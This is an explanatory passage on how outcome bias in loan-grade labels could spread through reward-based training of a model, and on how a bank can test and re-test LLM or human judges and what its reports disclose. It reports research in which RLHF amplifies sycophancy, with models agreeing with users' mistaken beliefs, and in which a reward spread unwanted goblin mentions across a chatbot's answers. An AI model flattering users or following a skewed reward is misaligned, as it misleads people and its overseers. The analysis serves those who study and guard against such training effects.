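A bias that is harmless in a single staff appraisal may matter more when a bank uses thousands of labels to train a model. Nobody appears to have trained a model on credit grades with a known outcome bias and measured the effect, but related research from 2026 suggests that the effect depends heavily on whether the errors in the labels follow a pattern.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models 814 times to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". Grading errors that followed no pattern barely spread to new questions. For example, one grader rewarded an arbitrary 35 percent of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 percent of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35 to 36 percent of its wrong answers to new questions, about the rate expected by chance.

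When a grader's errors follow a pattern, their effect spreads to many similar questions. The 750 training questions in Yue and Vance's experiment included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model already answered correctly. Yue and Vance changed only the grader's verdicts on those 12. The trained model refused to name 5 percent of the other former capitals it could name before training when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90 percent when the grader rejected them all. Its overall refusal rate stayed between 6 and 8 percent, so that rate would not have revealed the problem. In a separate test, a majority vote of five judges didn't help because the judges shared the same doubts.

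Outcome bias produces both kinds of error. Whether a particular loan defaults is mostly luck, so that part of the error should affect only that loan's grade. But riskier loans get lower grades on average, and a model can learn that pattern. The comparison with Yue and Vance is limited because their grader rejected correct answers outright, whereas a bias within the margin lowers many grades slightly. They also studied only short factual answers.

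Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula that shows how a small difference can grow. They study training that maximizes a learned reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. For two possible answers, their solution implies

new odds = old odds × *e*<sup>δ/*w*</sup>,

where δ is the difference in reward between the answers and *w* is the weight of the penalty. A lower weight lets training change the model more.

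Suppose a loan has a 20 percent chance of default, and approving and rejecting it are equally good. If a default lowers the grade for approving by 0.15 points and rejected loans have no recorded result, the average grade for approving is 0.03 points lower than for rejecting (0.20 × 0.15). A model that approved half of such loans before training would approve 43 percent afterwards with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 5 percent with a weight of 0.01. Real changes may be smaller, because this calculation assumes that the reward model learns the average grades exactly and that training reaches the best solution.

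Some training methods also magnify small differences in reward. Yue and Vance's method compares eight answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If four answers approve the loan, four reject it and only the 0.03-point bias separates their rewards, that bias influences training nearly as much as a 3-point difference would. Larger differences in the quality of the answers, or random variation in the rewards, would reduce the bias's influence.

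Shapira and colleagues tested whether the kind of answer a reward favors predicts how behavior changes. For about 30 to 40 percent of prompts that contained a user's mistaken belief, public reward models gave answers that agreed with the user a higher average score than answers that corrected them. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that a systematic shift in human ratings could affect a trained model's behavior by a similar route.

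OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. Responses with that personality made up only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The mentions also spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples of them in the data used to train a later model. OpenAI describes the rewards as particularly high, so this is evidence about a consistent preference, but not necessarily a small one.

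Training statistics may not show that training has gone wrong. In simulations with a constant error in the reward, *Stable but Wrong* (2026) found that performance on the true goal declined without any numerical sign of a problem.

A bank could choose a much smaller margin, but testing it would often be impractical. To keep approvals in the example from falling below 45 percent with a penalty weight of 0.01, the bias would have to be at most about 0.01 points. Showing that would take roughly 124,000 outcome pairs, even if the true bias were zero. Testing the trained model directly is more practical. Before and after training, the bank can give it close-call loans with default risks of, say, 4, 10 and 20 percent, priced so that approving and rejecting are equally good. If approvals fall mainly for the riskier loans, the bank should compare the model with one trained on grades from files without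 outcomes.

### When to repeat the test

The bank should repeat the full test whenever it changes the judge, the grading form, the redaction procedure or the types of cases. Updates to the judge need particular attention because they can change how severely it grades. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay graders and found that severity changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded essays 133 points lower than version 4.5 on a 1,000-point scale. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found no reliable change in accuracy in nine comparisons of neighboring MiniMax releases, but a judge's outcome bias can change even when its accuracy stays the same.

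Between full tests, the bank can have the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of files. Because the files never change, any lasting shift in their grades must come from the judge (*Who Drifted*, 2026). In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes in severity, but the smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100.

Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 gradings before a new version goes into use, and would withhold a judge that gives more than half of the cases the same score. The files should come from the bank's own work, because in their results the Mistral update ruined the scores for research proposals but not for code reviews.

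These quick checks can't replace the full test. A judge that becomes stricter by the same amount whether the loan was repaid or defaulted has the same outcome bias as before. Even with 100 outcome pairs, if the standard deviation is 1.2 points, the bank would reliably detect a blinded effect only if it were about a third of a point or larger.

Human reviewers also need retesting after major changes in staff or training. Outcome bias is unlikely to fade with time alone. In *Twin-2K-500*, ratings of successful and failed bypass operations differed by 0.78 points in the first round of the survey and still differed by 0.60 in a later one.

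### What a report must disclose

A reader needs enough detail to apply the rule independently. The report should include:

- the dated rule and every later change, with the reason for it
- the exact model version, settings and prompt, or the reviewers' experience and instructions
- the case files before and after redaction, or a representative sample if they are confidential
- the number of cases, raters and repeated sessions, and how many raters dropped out or were excluded from each group
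- the average rating in each of the five groups, and the outcome effects in points with confidence intervals for each type of case
- the results of the guessing tests, classifiers and memory checks, including any ex ante benchmarks
- the ratings of sound and unsound decisions before and after redaction
- every earlier attempt to test the protocol, including those that failed.

Earlier attempts matter because a bank can keep testing until a protocol passes by chance. A protocol whose true bias is exactly at the margin has up to a 5 percent chance of meeting the equivalence condition in one test, but up to a 40 percent chance of meeting it at least once in ten tests.

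Zhang and Yang's report is a useful example. They fixed their prompts and analysis code before each stage, logged 17 later changes, and listed every test with its result, including the failures. They had not chosen equivalence margins in advance, so they reported only which effect sizes their data ruled out and did not claim equivalence. A bank that sets its margin after seeing the ratings should also report only the effect sizes its data rule out, and should not call the result a pass.
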